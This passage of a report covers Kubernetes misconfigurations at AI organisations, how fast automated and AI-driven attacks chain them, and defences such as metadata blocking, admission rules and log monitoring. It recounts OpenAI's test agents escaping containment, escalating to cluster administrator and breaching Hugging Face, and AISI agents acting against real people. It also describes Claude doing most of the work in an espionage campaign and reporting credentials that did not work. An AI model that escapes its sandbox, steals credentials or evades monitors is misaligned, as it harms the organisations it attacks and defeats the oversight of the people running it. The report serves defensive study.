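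Microsoft (2026) examined fewer products in more detail. It studied several AI applications that customers run on Kubernetes, drawing on anonymised data from its security product, Defender for Cloud. The worst case was Mage AI, an open-source program for building data and AI pipelines. Administrators often install such programs with a Helm chart, a ready-made package of Kubernetes configuration files. Mage AI's official chart put the program's web page on the internet with no login. Visitors could run commands through it, and the program's service account had permissions that amounted to cluster administrator, so an outsider needed no escalation chain. Microsoft saw attackers exploiting this before Mage AI's developers turned authentication on by default.

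kagent, an open-source framework for running AI agents on Kubernetes, has a less dangerous default. It requires no login, but the standard installation doesn't put it on the internet. If an administrator does expose it, a stranger can ask its agents to start privileged pods or reveal stored keys, and the agents have the permissions to do it. Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio, a tool for designing groups of agents, also has no login by default and isn't public by default.

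Microsoft also looked at servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. It judged 15% of the remote servers severely insecure because they gave access to internal data and functions without authentication. Some were connected to personnel systems and private code. Many MCP servers use their own permissions regardless of who sends the request, so if one doesn't require a login, anyone who connects to it can reach everything it can. Microsoft also says misconfigurations account for more than half of the attacks it sees on cloud workloads. It gives no sample size for either figure, and the data come from customers of a product that detects such exposures.

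### Secrets that AI companies have leaked

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in 2025, is also a cloud security vendor's study, but unlike the scans, it covers a defined list of AI companies. Wiz searched for credentials leaked by the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, excluding the few with no GitHub presence, and found verified secrets from 65% of the remaining companies.

The researchers searched places that ordinary scanners often skip, including old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and the logs of automated builds. They also searched the personal projects of people they identified as employees. One leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other keys exposed the training data for many models. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub.

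The 65% figure counts companies with at least one leak, whether the key opened a minor service or a store of private models. A larger company has more employees who might make a mistake, so it is more likely to be counted even if each employee is careful. Wiz also says it began by expecting that any AI company with enough code on GitHub would have leaked something. However, it found a company with 60 public projects and no leak, which it takes as a sign that good management of secrets can prevent leaks.

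Even with those reservations, this is probably the best available estimate of how common any one weakness is at AI companies. It covers only what reached a public website, so it excludes keys in a cluster's secret objects or environment variables, like those the agents found at Hugging Face.

### Faults that recur in configuration files

Academic researchers have studied Kubernetes settings on a larger scale, though not at AI labs in particular. For *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied used three automated tools to check 10,000 configuration files from public GitHub projects, 1,000 for each year from 2015 to 2024. They found 14,375 faults after removing duplicates.

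The researchers rated 60.19% of the faults low in severity, 38.27% medium and 1.54% high, or about 220 high-severity faults in 10,000 files. A remark in the paper that nearly a quarter were severe contradicts these figures. The high-severity faults included privileged containers and pods with access to the node's own files. Settings for service accounts, roles and role bindings fared worst, with more than half of their faults rated medium or high.

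The same researchers then compared early and stable versions of 73 projects distributed as Helm charts, to see what developers fix as software matures.

| Type of fault | Share corrected by the stable version |
|---|---|
| Resource limits and health checks | 55% |
| File system settings | 42.86% |
| Container images and network security | 24.14% |
| Encryption and permission management | 17.22% |
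| Access and privileges | 16.28% |
| All faults | 21.43% (72 of 336) |

The stable versions also contained 21 new faults. Developers mostly fixed the faults that make a program crash or run slowly and left most of the less visible security faults alone. A chart labelled "stable" therefore hasn't necessarily had its permissions reviewed.

Ghorab and Saied (2025), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, ran three scanning tools on 2,097 files from the old official repository of Helm charts and found 1,686 distinct faults. Nearly half (779) were in Deployments, the objects that tell Kubernetes which pods to keep running. Roles, including cluster-wide ones, had only 93, but the researchers gave cluster-wide roles the highest risk rating. One tool reported 1,082 faults and another only 611, so a company that uses a single scanner may miss many of its own faults.

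Two other studies examined settings that affect how far an intruder can go. Linux divides the root user's powers into separate "capabilities", such as changing network settings. A careful developer removes them all from a container and restores only those it needs. *KubeCap* (2026) found that developers had removed them all in only 19.33% of 150 open-source projects that define containers. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) found 634 network misconfigurations that could help an attacker move sideways through a cluster, in 287 open-source applications from six organisations.

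### How far the general figures apply to labs

These percentages can't be taken as rates for AI labs. The GitHub sample included projects regardless of popularity, so it may well contain exercises and abandoned projects, and it gave files from 2015 the same weight as files from 2024. A fault in a file may also be harmless in practice, because the cluster can block privileged pods and someone may have corrected the permissions after installation.

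Findings about default settings probably carry over to AI labs better than misconfiguration rates do. A lab that installs a common package gets the permissions the package's developers chose, unless somebody changes them. In 2022, Palo Alto Networks found that 62.5% of the platforms it examined put powerful credentials on every node, and a lab using one of those platforms would get that setup in the same way. A storage driver gave OpenAI's agents broad permissions at Hugging Face, and companies usually install such drivers ready-made.

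Internet scans are weaker evidence about AI labs, because many of the systems they find belong to others. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes that Ollama, a popular program for running models, is used on machines ranging from developers' laptops to cloud servers. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered 320,012 public addresses that serve language models and found that over 40% used unencrypted connections. It also found that software meant for local use or development often exposed internal functions without a login, while software built for production was better protected. A large lab's main services are more likely to resemble the production software.

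The table below grades the evidence that AI organisations have each weakness. "Strong" means that at least two named organisations have confirmed it, "moderate" means that one has, and "weak" means that no named organisation has confirmed it and the evidence comes from elsewhere. The grades do not measure how many AI organisations have the weakness.

| Misconfiguration or exposure | Confirmed at | Other evidence | Strength |
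|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials stored where an intruder can read them | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR | 65% of the AI companies Wiz searched had leaked secrets | Strong |
| Service accounts with too many permissions | Hugging Face, OpenAI | Developers seldom correct access faults in Helm charts | Strong |
| One credential shared by many workloads or clusters | Hugging Face, OpenAI | Little, because configuration files don't show it | Strong |
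| Internet-facing system usable without a login | METR, Anthropic | Scans of Ray and other AI tools | Strong |
| Pods that can reach instance metadata | Hugging Face | Some providers' defaults allow it | Moderate |
| Clusters that accept privileged pods | Hugging Face | Privileged containers in public configuration files | Moderate |
| Build jobs that run new outside code automatically | OpenAI | None in these studies | Moderate |
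| Ray clusters open to the internet | No named lab | Lumelsky and Elbaz mention startups and research labs | Weak |
| Agent tools and connectors without authentication | No named lab | 15% of remote MCP servers, according to Microsoft | Weak |
| Containers with Linux capabilities they don't need | No named lab | About four in five projects in *KubeCap* | Weak |

Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, and METR tests them. If "AI lab" means only a company that develops the most capable models, the only named cases are OpenAI and Anthropic, and only OpenAI's case provides public evidence about permissions inside a cluster.

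### Which cases become public

A misconfiguration at a lab usually becomes public only if an outsider finds it and somebody publishes the details. An independent researcher found METR's database bug, and a journalist told Anthropic about its open files. Wiz reports that almost half of its notifications to companies about leaked secrets either didn't reach them or got no answer. The public record therefore makes an organisation that stays silent look safer than METR, which published its mistakes.

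The published record also covers some kinds of weakness better than others. Anyone can find an open dashboard from outside, but an intruder has to be inside the cluster to see an overpowered service account. Even after a break-in, investigators learn most about the permissions the intruder used. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had no reason to try every account once one had worked. Overbroad internal permissions are therefore probably more common at labs than the published cases suggest, and exposed dashboards may be overrepresented.

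### Are large labs better defended?

A large lab could object, with some support, that most of this evidence concerns startups, hobbyists and careless defaults, while it employs security specialists and reviews what it installs. METR kept its most sensitive material behind separate barriers and believes neither attack reached it. Anthropic's exposed files were mostly discarded images and drafts for its website. The same errors would have had far worse consequences in a system that held model weights. The companies limited the damage partly by separating important systems from unimportant ones.

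But a larger lab also has more clusters, more internal tools and more staff who can put a key in the wrong place, and an attacker needs only one weak point. METR's stolen key was on a researcher's personal machine, outside the controls METR had built for its own systems. OpenAI is among the best-funded labs, but its agents still found service accounts in its research infrastructure that gave them a path to cluster administrator access.

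Large labs very likely have fewer open dashboards than the average operator, since anyone can scan for these from outside and fixing one is easy. There is much less reason to think their internal permissions are tighter than average. Tightening permissions means interrupting research to remove access that may turn out to be necessary, and no lab has published an audit showing that it has done this.

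## How fast automated attackers chain these weaknesses

If permissions inside AI labs are as loose as they are elsewhere, a lab's security depends partly on whether its staff can respond before an intruder reaches the next credential. Published attack times range from 86 seconds to 41 hours, and much of that range comes from differences in what was timed.

### Four times that people confuse

Step time is how long an attacker takes to carry out one known action, such as logging in with a stolen key. Search time is how long the attacker takes to find a path that works, including failed attempts. Goal time is how long the attacker takes to get from a stated starting point to what it wanted, such as a copy of a database, including any waiting. Response time is how long defenders take to notice the attack and cut off the attacker's access.

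Each step of an automated attack was fast long before language models, because ordinary scripts run as fast as the machine allows. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers left decoy Amazon keys on an exposed AI server for five days. Six separate attack systems stole keys, and most of the stolen keys were in use against Amazon's live services in under 90 seconds. The study was small, and testing a key only confirms that it works.

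AI agents probably make the most difference to search time. A script usually stops when it hits a condition its author didn't anticipate, whereas an agent can read the error message and try another approach.

For defenders, the important comparison is between goal time and response time, but the two are rarely measured from the same point. Goal time starts at the break-in, whereas defenders usually measure response time from the first alert, which leaves out any time the intrusion went unnoticed.

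### What happened in real intrusions

Sharma and Sedai (2026), in *Breached in 86 seconds*, reconstructed a credential theft from a cluster on Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. They timed it from when a malicious software package arrived in a pod running an AI model to when the pod's credentials left the cluster. The attacker didn't need to break out of the container.

AI was the target in this case, but Sharma and Sedai, who work for Microsoft, don't attribute the attack to an AI agent. Code inside a package can collect credentials without one. The 86 seconds don't cover how the package got into the pod or anything the thief did with the credentials afterwards, so the figure is best read as the time for one step. Sharma and Sedai say that breaches lasting hours or days are still the norm. Even so, a person alerted the moment the package arrived would have had less than a minute and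 a half to act. There probably would have been no alert, because machine-learning clusters install packages thousands of times a day and security teams have learned to ignore these installs.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, has reported two intrusions with clearer signs of AI on the attacker's side. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an organisation's Amazon account on 28 November 2025. The attacker took valid credentials from public storage and was running code with administrator rights eight minutes later. Those eight minutes included a survey of the account and some wrong guesses, such as first targeting a user whose name suggested administrator rights that it didn't have. They don't include the time spent looking for exposed storage.

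Brucato and Clark infer from the style of the code, the speed at which it appeared, and its mistakes that the attacker used a language model. The mistakes are of a kind such models tend to make. The attacker tried to enter accounts whose numbers were just the digits in ascending or descending order, and one script referred to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist. Comments in Serbian suggest that a person was also involved. Brucato and Clark don't estimate how much of the work the person and the model each did, and someone who asked a chatbot for scripts and ran them by hand could have left many of the same traces.

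After gaining administrator rights, the attacker used 19 identities in all, ran AI models at the victim's expense, and started a costly GPU machine, which it shut down five minutes later. Brucato and Clark couldn't determine the attacker's final goal, so the eight minutes can't be read as the time taken to reach it.

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 as the first Sysdig had captured in which an AI agent drove the attack. The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running data-analysis code, then collected cloud credentials and eventually copied an internal database.

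Clark says the attack took less than an hour, but the times he lists run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, which is almost 69 minutes. The attacker did nothing visible for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. The rest of the attack took under six minutes, including 113 seconds for the last phase, in which the attacker copied the database.

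Clark attributes a pause at this point to the attacker moving credentials from one set of tools to another, and a gap that long fits this explanation. A person may well have moved them, in which case the attack wasn't fully automatic. Clark's evidence for an agent comes from the phases after the break-in. A planning note in Chinese appeared among the commands, the attacker formatted output as if another program would read it, and the attacker guessed at the contents of a database that nothing on the machine had identified. Clark concedes that a careful human programmer might format output this way too. Together, these signs make an agent the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from only one side of the connection.

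Anthropic had a better view because the attackers were using its own model, Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Its operators chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

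Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People still had to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. These times seem to include only active work, so they may leave out hours spent waiting for approval.

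At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, but each phase still took hours. Some of the effort was wasted because Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, and the operators had to check its claims. The operation took place in September 2025, and models tested since then need much less supervision.

### Tests without defenders

Field reports cover only attacks that someone noticed and chose to publish, whereas researchers running a controlled test can count failures. After Anthropic's disclosure, Unit 42 built a system called Zealot to find out what AI agents could do in a cloud environment. A supervising agent directed three others, which specialised in networks, web applications and cloud permissions. Unit 42 put Zealot on a machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment with planted weaknesses. Its only instruction was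 to get sensitive data out of the BigQuery database service, and it did so using credentials from the metadata service and an account with too many permissions.

According to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, Zealot took two to three minutes to get from initial access to the data. That time seems to exclude the earlier scouting, where Unit 42 describes the most trouble. The network agent would examine an irrelevant machine at length, and people sometimes had to step in to break a loop. Unit 42 published no success rate or cost and describes no defenders. Zealot shows that agents can complete such a chain, but not how often they would. The researchers also knew in advance that a route existed.

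The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published their success rates on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed 22 steps on average.

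| Range | Model | Published | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
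| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easy in two respects. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks, and the attacker starts with access to them.

In the spring it was reasonable to doubt how much these results meant. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) calculated that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of test networks, found that the leading systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

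Later results have weakened both judgements. In December, AISI's report on its Zero Energy range (2026) described a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That amount would barely pay for an hour of a specialist's time, although Bowley was writing about a different network.

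The result has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The reported time is from the fastest of 12 runs. A model with an 80% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all 12, so the true rate could be that low. Zero Energy also simulates a corporate network rather than a shared AI cluster.

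AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. It doesn't measure the model's speed, since a model with a 20-hour horizon might finish a 20-hour task in one hour or in thirty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

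### Finding flaws and avoiding detection

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has the clearest measurements of search time. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software. The model could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised it but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Within 12 hours, it had a working privilege escalation exploit for an operating system. It took 29 hours to exploit a browser, and the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

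Misconfigurations may be quicker to find than these software flaws because the attacker doesn't have to develop an exploit, but there is less evidence on this. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of their own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Two weeks was the length of the project, not a measured search time, but the exercise used real settings rather than planted ones.

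Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on multi-stage attacks that require planning and recovery from setbacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's success rate at 59% on average, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt at only one of the ten scenarios. Across all its tests, Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text.

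A smaller set of tests suggests that the same speed might not hold against defenders. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of attempts at evasion, or getting past defences unnoticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 51%, so evasion barely improved between the two models even though attacking ability rose sharply. The set had only 22 challenges, too few for the exact percentages to be reliable. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

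### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if failed attempts have few consequences. If each attempt at some stage of an attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, 20 attempts give an 18% chance of success and 300 attempts give 95%.

Suppose the attack has four necessary stages, each with the same odds. With 20 attempts at each stage, the chance of completing the chain is 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%. With 300 attempts at each stage, it is about 82%. Making 15 times as many attempts makes the attack more than 700 times as likely to succeed, even if the odds of each attempt stay the same.

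A person would find 1,200 mostly failed attempts tedious and time-consuming. At one attempt a minute, a single agent would need at most 20 hours, and ten agents sharing the work would need at most two.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. Some clusters have no weakness at a given stage, so p is zero there. Suppose p is 2% in half of all clusters and zero in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 300 attempts now succeed at that stage in about 50% of clusters instead of 95%. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and more runs might not have helped if it lacked a necessary skill.

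Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. An agent can learn from a failed attempt, and several agents can share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A single administrator credential may also make the next two stages unnecessary.

Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of triggering an alert, 80 attempts have about an 8% chance of triggering at least one, and 1,200 attempts have a 70% chance. An attacker who makes many attempts is therefore easier to catch, if someone reads the alert and acts on it.

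### The reported times side by side

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Sedai | Malicious package reaches a pod | Credentials leave the cluster | 86 seconds | Step time |
| CyberDesserts | Attacker steals a decoy key | Attacker tries it on Amazon's services | Under 90 seconds for most keys | Step time |
| Clark, last phase | First login to an internal gateway | Attacker has the database | 113 seconds | Step time, some search |
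| Zealot, from daily.dev | Initial access | Agents have the data | 2–3 minutes | Goal time, planted route |
| Brucato and Clark | Attacker steals credentials | Code runs with administrator rights | 8 minutes | Search time |
| Clark, whole attack | First connection | Attacker has the database | 69 minutes | Goal time |
| Anthropic, break-in | Scanning begins | Claude has explored the internal network | 1–4 hours | Search time |
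| Anthropic, data theft | Login with stolen credentials | Claude has sorted the data | 2–6 hours | Goal time for one phase |
| Zero Energy, from Thesis9 | Run begins | Model solves the range | 5 hours 18 minutes (fastest) | Goal time |
| OpenAI, operating system | Model receives the task | Exploit works | Within 12 hours | Search time |
| OpenAI, browser | Model receives the task | Exploit works on the official release | 41 hours | Search time |
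| OpenAI's responders, 19 July 2026 | Monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders begin to stop the test | 5 hours 34 minutes | Response time |
| Anthropic's investigators, 2025 | Anthropic detects the campaign | Investigators have mapped its extent | 10 days | Response time |
| Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023 | State Department notices the intrusion | Microsoft has revoked the key | Up to 18 days | Response time |

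The attack times can't be meaningfully averaged because they are measured between different events, and one of the intervals lies inside another. The longest is about 1,700 times the shortest, so two or three slow cases would determine the average. The sample is also biased towards fast attacks. Security vendors have a reason to publish their most alarming cases, Thesis9 gives the fastest run, and intruders who gave up after a week don't appear.

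The response times come from equally varied cases. Anthropic's ten days is how long it spent, as a model supplier, investigating its customers. It banned accounts as it found them, so some attackers lost access sooner. The 2023 case involved no AI. Only OpenAI's figure comes from defenders of a cluster trying to stop AI agents, and it is based on a single case.

Unit 42 argues that defenders must now contain an intrusion in seconds. This is true of individual steps, since nobody can reliably read an alert and revoke a credential within 86 seconds, but it is less clear for whole attacks. Attacks that take an hour or more to reach their goal, and up to 13 hours at Hugging Face, leave time for a person to intervene if an early step triggers an alert and that person has the authority to act on it.

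### What a fair test would need

None of these tests timed an AI agent against people who were trying to stop it. According to AISI, its ranges in mid-2026 had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent's time in them is weak evidence of how fast it could go while trying to stay hidden.

A test on a defended AI cluster would start every run from the same place, perhaps an ordinary agent's pod with its usual token, and end at a fixed result such as cluster administrator. The cluster would need GPU nodes, shared services and real training jobs. The jobs matter because Sharma and Sedai found that an attacker's requests to the metadata service look the same as legitimate ones. Those requests would stand out on a quiet test network, so the test would overstate how well the defenders perform.

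The defenders would work normal shifts with their usual tools and wouldn't know when an attack was coming. Researchers would record when the first alert appeared, when a person read it, when someone decided to act, and when the attacker lost access. OpenAI's experience on 19 July suggests that deciding to act can take far longer than raising the alert.

To find out how much of the speed comes from AI, the researchers would give the same starting point to a human specialist and to an ordinary script. They would also run the agents with safeguards on and off, because AISI's results with safeguards off don't show what a member of the public can do with the same model.

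The results would have to include every run, even the slow and failed ones. Defenders are most likely to stop slow runs, and a stopped run has no time to goal, so leaving out stopped runs would make the agents look faster than they are. A more useful headline figure would be the share of runs in which the agent reached its goal before losing access, published with the cost and the full range of times.

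The cluster would also have to be cut off from the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which AISI allowed agents internet access. In July 2026, AISI discovered that some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

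## Measures that interrupt a chain

Some of Hugging Face's controls stopped the agents in July 2026, in the closest thing to a public test of defences against AI attackers. The security company Anzenna identified four of these controls from Hugging Face's timeline. The captured nodes' cloud role had no permission to change anything, so Amazon's cloud refused every destructive request the agents sent. (The requests were dry runs, which check permission without making the change, but real ones would have been refused too.) The main database accepted connections only from listed addresses, and the agents' two attempts to connect timed out. A rule in the build system blocked a malicious build. The dataset software fetched files only from approved web addresses, so the agents couldn't use it to contact other services.

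The agents got past that last control by having the software read local files, which the address list didn't cover. The control worked as designed but removed only one route, and every measure against escalation chains has the same limit.

### Metadata access and workload identity

Blocking pods from the instance metadata service stops an intruder in a pod from using it to get the node's cloud credentials. noze reports that Hugging Face did this across its cluster only after the intrusion. The block is quick to turn on, but any program that relies on the node's identity will then fail, so administrators first have to find these programs and give them their own identities. The block doesn't cover pods that share the node's network, or an intruder who already has root access on the node.

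Giving every workload its own identity takes longer because someone has to write and maintain a role for each kind of job, and a lab that starts hundreds of experiments a week needs software to do this. An intruder who takes over a pod still gets that pod's permissions, but responders can see in the logs which job was responsible and revoke its access without stopping the others.

Separate identities do little to protect against flaws in a service that every job can reach. After OpenAI's agents lost their shared package-server credential, they got back on the internet within days through other flaws in the same server.

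### Short-lived tokens and credential proxies

A system can limit how long a token is valid, which service accepts it, and who may present it. The last limit usually requires proof that the request comes from a machine holding a matching key, which makes a stolen token useless on machines without that key. Ideally, the key is stored in a security chip from which nobody can copy it.

The main drawback of these measures is reduced reliability. A training run that lasts for weeks has to renew its tokens hundreds of times, and it may fail if the issuing service is down when a renewal is due. Tailscale, which makes the VPN that Hugging Face used, can keep a device's key in a security chip, but it turned this off by default on Linux and Windows because of faults on some users' hardware.

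Short credential lifetimes are more useful against credentials that have left the system, such as a key that someone forgot in a public dataset, than against an intruder who is still inside. At Hugging Face, the agent used the connector's credential more than two hours after reading it, so a one-hour credential would have expired by then. But the agent could probably have read the object again and found a fresh one.

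Tailscale describes two ways to keep permanent credentials away from workloads. A vault can hold the permanent credential and hand out only temporary ones, though Tailscale concedes this takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. Alternatively, the workload can send its request to a proxy without a credential, and the proxy adds one and passes the request on. Tailscale sells such a proxy and says that, fully deployed, it would have prevented the agent from reading the 136 keys. It says most of its customers haven't looked at the product yet.

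The claim about the 136 keys is plausible, but such a proxy is a connector, the kind of service that made the agent an administrator of two clusters. An intruder in an authorised pod can't copy the credential but can still use it through the proxy, so the proxy needs strict rules about which requests it accepts from whom. The proxy still helps because an agent can't hand over a key it doesn't have. METR lost about $600,000 worth of model access because an agent gave an attacker a key.

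### Separate credentials and protected signing keys

A connector that serves ten clusters should have ten credentials, each valid in one cluster and none in the system:masters group. The company then has to track and replace all ten, and Anzenna adds an emergency way into each cluster in case the normal one fails. Anzenna considers this upkeep the hard part and advises companies to budget for it as a project with an owner. Separate credentials limit the damage when one cluster's credential leaks, but they don't help if an intruder takes over the running connector, which still has all ten.

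Signing keys need stronger protection because a thief can use them to create identities. A hardware security module or a cloud provider's key service can store the key and never release it. The login system sends it each new token and gets back a signature. This costs money and slows logins slightly, and logins fail if the module or service is unreachable. Some commercial software is designed to store the key in its own files, so a customer can't always make the change without the vendor.

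An intruder who controls the login system can still request signatures, but only while that access lasts, and the module that holds the signing key can log each request. With this measure in place, the agents that broke into the package server at OpenAI on 13 July might still have obtained an administrator token, but they would have had no copy of the key to leave for others.

### Rules against privileged pods

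After identifying who made a request and confirming that RBAC permits it, the API server can apply a further check called admission control. Kubernetes has built-in admission rules at three levels. Anzenna recommends the strictest, "restricted", which rejects privileged pods and pods that use the node's own files. Administrators can run the rules in a warning mode first to see what would break.

Storage drivers, networking plug-ins and some GPU software need extra privileges, so administrators usually exempt the namespaces where these run from rules against privileged pods. Any account that can create pods in an exempt namespace can then create a privileged one. Hugging Face's storage driver could create pods in every namespace, so a rule with the usual exemptions might not have stopped the agent that held the driver's token. Administrators also have to check which accounts can create pods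 outside their own namespace, as Anzenna advises. The rules have to stop an intruder before it becomes a cluster administrator, because a cluster administrator can normally change them.

### Kernels, virtual machines and separate clusters

Ordinary containers on a node share its kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can let code in a container take over the machine and everything else on it. This happened at OpenAI on 19 July 2026, through a Linux flaw that was already public. Patching the kernel fixes a known flaw but usually requires restarting the node, which interrupts any training on it. Patches don't help against flaws nobody has reported, and GPT-6 Astra produced a working privilege escalation exploit for an operating system within 12 hours.

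Operators of untrusted code can put a stronger barrier between it and the host's kernel.

| Arrangement | What separates the code from other work | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The shared kernel's own restrictions | Very little | Flaws in the shared kernel |
| Sandboxed kernel | A second kernel, running as a normal program, that handles most requests to the operating system | Slower file and network operations, and some software won't run | Flaws in the second kernel and in the few host functions it uses |
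| Virtual machine | A full kernel of its own and simulated hardware | More memory, slower starts and harder sharing of GPUs | Flaws in the virtualisation software |
| Dedicated cluster | Separate nodes, API server and permissions | Idle processors and more administration | Credentials and services shared with other clusters |

A sandboxed kernel suits short jobs that mostly compute, such as running an agent's test scripts. Virtual machines are the better default for code from a model that can find kernel flaws, and microVMs, which omit most of the simulated hardware, start quickly enough for many short jobs. A dedicated cluster instead protects against a job whose Kubernetes permissions turn out to be too broad, and an operator can run virtual machines inside one.

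In the July attacks, two agents separately gained root access on 9 July in the virtual machines that held their test sandboxes. OpenAI reports no escape from a virtual machine, and its outbound network controls blocked the second agent's attempt to reach the internet. That agent got out through the package server instead. Ten days later, agents broke out of the package server's container, not their own. Putting every agent's job in a virtual machine would have left both routes open.

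In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI made a basic design error by isolating the agents from one another but letting them all reach a shared component that had network access. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break their sandboxes, so they have added further barriers. In Horatau's view, OpenAI should have assumed the same about its own sandboxes.

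### What identity misuse looks like in logs

An intruder with a valid credential triggers few malware alerts, so defenders have to look for valid identities doing unusual things. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends combining records from the machines with the Kubernetes audit log and the cloud provider's log. Most of the signs that Elastic and Anzenna list can also have innocent causes.

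| Sign | Where it appears | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a node's cloud credentials from outside the company's network | Cloud log | A recent change to the network |
| One VPN key adds many devices | VPN log | A large batch of build machines |
| An account requests tokens for other accounts | Kubernetes audit log | The kubelet and some automation do this routinely |
| An account reads many secrets in quick succession | Kubernetes audit log | Deployment software is restarting |
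| Someone creates a privileged pod | Kubernetes audit log | An administrator is installing a driver |
| A workload suddenly checks what it is permitted to do | Kubernetes audit log | An engineer is debugging |

Some of these signs were very clear at Hugging Face. According to Tailscale, the agent used one stolen key to add 181 nodes to the company's private network.

Searching the logs for stolen data worked much less well. The agents had compressed and scrambled the data, so a simple scan found only about a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after it worked out the scheme. Records of who requested which token avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the intruder's messages contain.

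Elastic also lists signs that an attacker is an AI agent. The agent may repeat a command that has already succeeded, follow a skilled step with a malformed one, or mention a benchmark in its searches. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for an investigation, but not as grounds for blocking. It replayed the Hugging Face attack through its product using invented data. This shows that the software can connect the steps, but not how many false alarms it would raise on a busy cluster.

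### From an alert to a stopped job

Hugging Face's monitoring software connected the signals correctly, according to Anzenna, but it didn't raise the alert's severity, so it never paged the staff on call. OpenAI's responders acted on the alert of 19 July, but more than five hours passed before they began to stop the test. An alert has to reach someone who can stop the job without having to persuade anyone else first.

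In June, responders needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed that default. A monitor reads its models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

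OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after studying the attack and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms.

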